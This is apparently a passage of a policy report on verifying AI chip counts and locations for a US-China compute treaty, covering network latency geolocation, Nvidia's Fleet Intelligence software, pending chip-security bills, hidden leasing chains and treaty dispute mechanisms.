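Nine hours is fast enough to check hardware, since a rack of 72 chips weighs more than a tonne and nobody could quietly remove 500 racks in that time. It is too slow to protect usage records, which an operator could alter in minutes. Operators could therefore send inspectors a digital fingerprint of each day's records, a short code that no longer matches if anyone edits them. Inspectors would learn nothing about customers from the code, but they couldn't use it to check that the records were accurate when the fingerprint was made.

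### Locating chips remotely

Inspectors could visit less often if they could check a chip's location over a network. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes the leading method. A trusted "landmark" server at a known place sends a message to the chip, which returns a reply signed with its own cryptographic identity. The time this takes limits how far away the chip can be:

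maximum distance = signal speed × round-trip time ÷ 2

Signals in optical fiber travel about 200 kilometers per millisecond. A chip that answers a server in Johor within 5 milliseconds must therefore be within 500 kilometers of it, which rules out China. An operator could delay the reply to make the chip seem farther away, but could make it seem closer only by copying its secret key or using a faster link. The method is less useful near borders, since it couldn't reliably distinguish a chip in Detroit from one across the river in Windsor, Ontario.

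IAPS's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* compares location technology with on-site inspections, which work well but cost a lot, and remote video tours, which an operator could stage or fake with AI. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy & Law objects that the technology can be brittle, some versions are easy to fool, and nobody has tested it at scale. In March 2026 the US chip industry's main trade association called the requirements in one location-tracking bill potentially unworkable. But Representative Bill Foster, a sponsor of the bill, says Nvidia staff told him privately that the company could meet the requirements, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026). The staff put nothing in writing, and Nvidia has not confirmed his account.

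On 30 November 2026, Nvidia said that specialist cloud companies outside the United States would have to install Fleet Intelligence, its software for confirming the identity and location of GPUs. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* reports that the software covers more than 100,000 GPUs and that Nvidia also plans physical checks after delivery. The company has not announced any penalties for refusing. If all 100,000 were B200s, they would amount to 250,000 H100e, or just over 1% of the AI compute sold by the end of 2025. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) reports that the software can cryptographically confirm the authenticity of only Nvidia's two newest chip generations.

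A treaty couldn't adopt Nvidia's system unchanged. The data goes to a service that Nvidia runs, and China's internet regulator summoned the company in July 2025 over suspected backdoors in the H20. Beijing would probably want landmark servers that both governments had inspected, and Huawei's chips would need an equivalent feature. Even then, the system could locate only the chips that responded. A chip that didn't respond might be broken, switched off or in another country.

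### The bills in Congress

The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, would require location checks on exported AI chips. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed it in March 2026, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*. By November the Senate had included the act in its version of the annual defense bill, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). Congress was still considering the chip measures on 3 December. The head of one advocacy group put the chance that at least a couple would pass as high as 65%, according to Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026).

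*Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Huizenga, 2026), offered in June, is a detailed version of the text. It would allow on-site audits, statements from trusted companies or network checks, and would not direct the Commerce Department to require a remote off switch. The department could keep a record of each exported chip's location and current end user.

That record would contain much of what a treaty register needs, but only for exported chips. The text excludes chips in the United States, which hosted about 70% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, and the record would also omit Chinese-made chips in China. Foster plans to propose a stricter bill next year that would require each advanced chip to verify a license before connecting. Such a system could enforce a cap as well as check compliance, but China is unlikely to accept one that Washington alone controls.

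None of these methods identifies the user, because a chip in Johor gives the same location no matter who rents it. The Remote Access Security Act, which deals with such rentals, is still pending. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes a revised version of another bill, the AI OVERWATCH Act, that would permanently ban China's remote access to the most advanced chips.

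Nvidia is asking cloud companies to guarantee that restricted companies won't use its chips remotely, according to World Journal's *防走私 Nvidia加強AI晶片出口管控 靠這一招追蹤海外GPU流向*. Nvidia can hold a cloud company responsible if its guarantee proves false, but an inspector would still need to see the contracts and identity checks behind the guarantee.

### Split leases, layered companies and a minimum size

A company can make its compute harder to count by splitting a large rental among several suppliers or by renting through intermediaries. Each intermediary adds a set of records, often in another country. If inspectors had a 90% chance of tracing each link correctly, they would trace a whole chain of five links only 59% of the time.

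The model clause applies its minimum of about 760 H100e to a company and its affiliates together, which works only if inspectors can recognize the affiliates. The size of the minimum determines how many seemingly unrelated customers a company would need to hide 100,000 H100e:

| Minimum size | Customers needed |
|---|---|
| 10,000 H100e | More than 10 |
| 760 H100e | More than 130 |
| 16 H100e | More than 6,000 |

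The lowest figure is the cluster size in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues. It would make hiding very difficult, but would also put many small laboratories on the register and spread inspectors thin. The middle figure seems a sensible compromise, because 130 customers with common funding, staff or software would probably leave evidence of their links.

Inspectors could also focus on compute suppliers. A small number of data centers hold most advanced chips, so inspectors could ask the operator of each large site to account for its whole capacity instead of searching for every suspicious customer. If the named customers used only 70% of a busy cluster's capacity, the operator would have to explain the rest.

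### Settling disputes

Some cases would remain unclear even with good records, so the treaty would need a joint commission. The INF Treaty had a Special Verification Commission, which either side could convene to discuss compliance. A compute commission could also agree on the H100e value of each new chip and decide which company controls a joint venture.

The INF commission adapted well when the Soviet Union broke up. Six of the successor states had sites open to inspection, according to *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty*. Turkmenistan and Uzbekistan, which had one site each, remained participants but, with the other parties' agreement, did not attend the commission's sessions. Malaysia or the UAE could have a similarly light role, with the right to attend when a dispute concerned a site on its territory.

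But the commission could act only by agreement. The United States accused Russia of testing and deploying a banned cruise missile, but meetings in 2016 and 2017 failed to settle the dispute, and the United States gave notice of withdrawal in February 2019. A compute treaty could send factual disputes to a neutral expert, as the Indus Waters Treaty of 1960 does for technical disagreements between India and Pakistan. For example, an expert could decide who controls Swiftdata if its owners opened their records.

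The treaty would also have to specify how disputed chips count in the meantime, since 90 days on a large cluster is long enough to train a powerful model. If one government or its companies withheld records, the chips could count toward that government's cap until the records arrived. If both governments cooperated and the evidence was still unclear, each could count half the chips toward its cap for up to 60 days while the expert decided. This would be a poor permanent rule, but it would keep the chips from going uncounted during that time.
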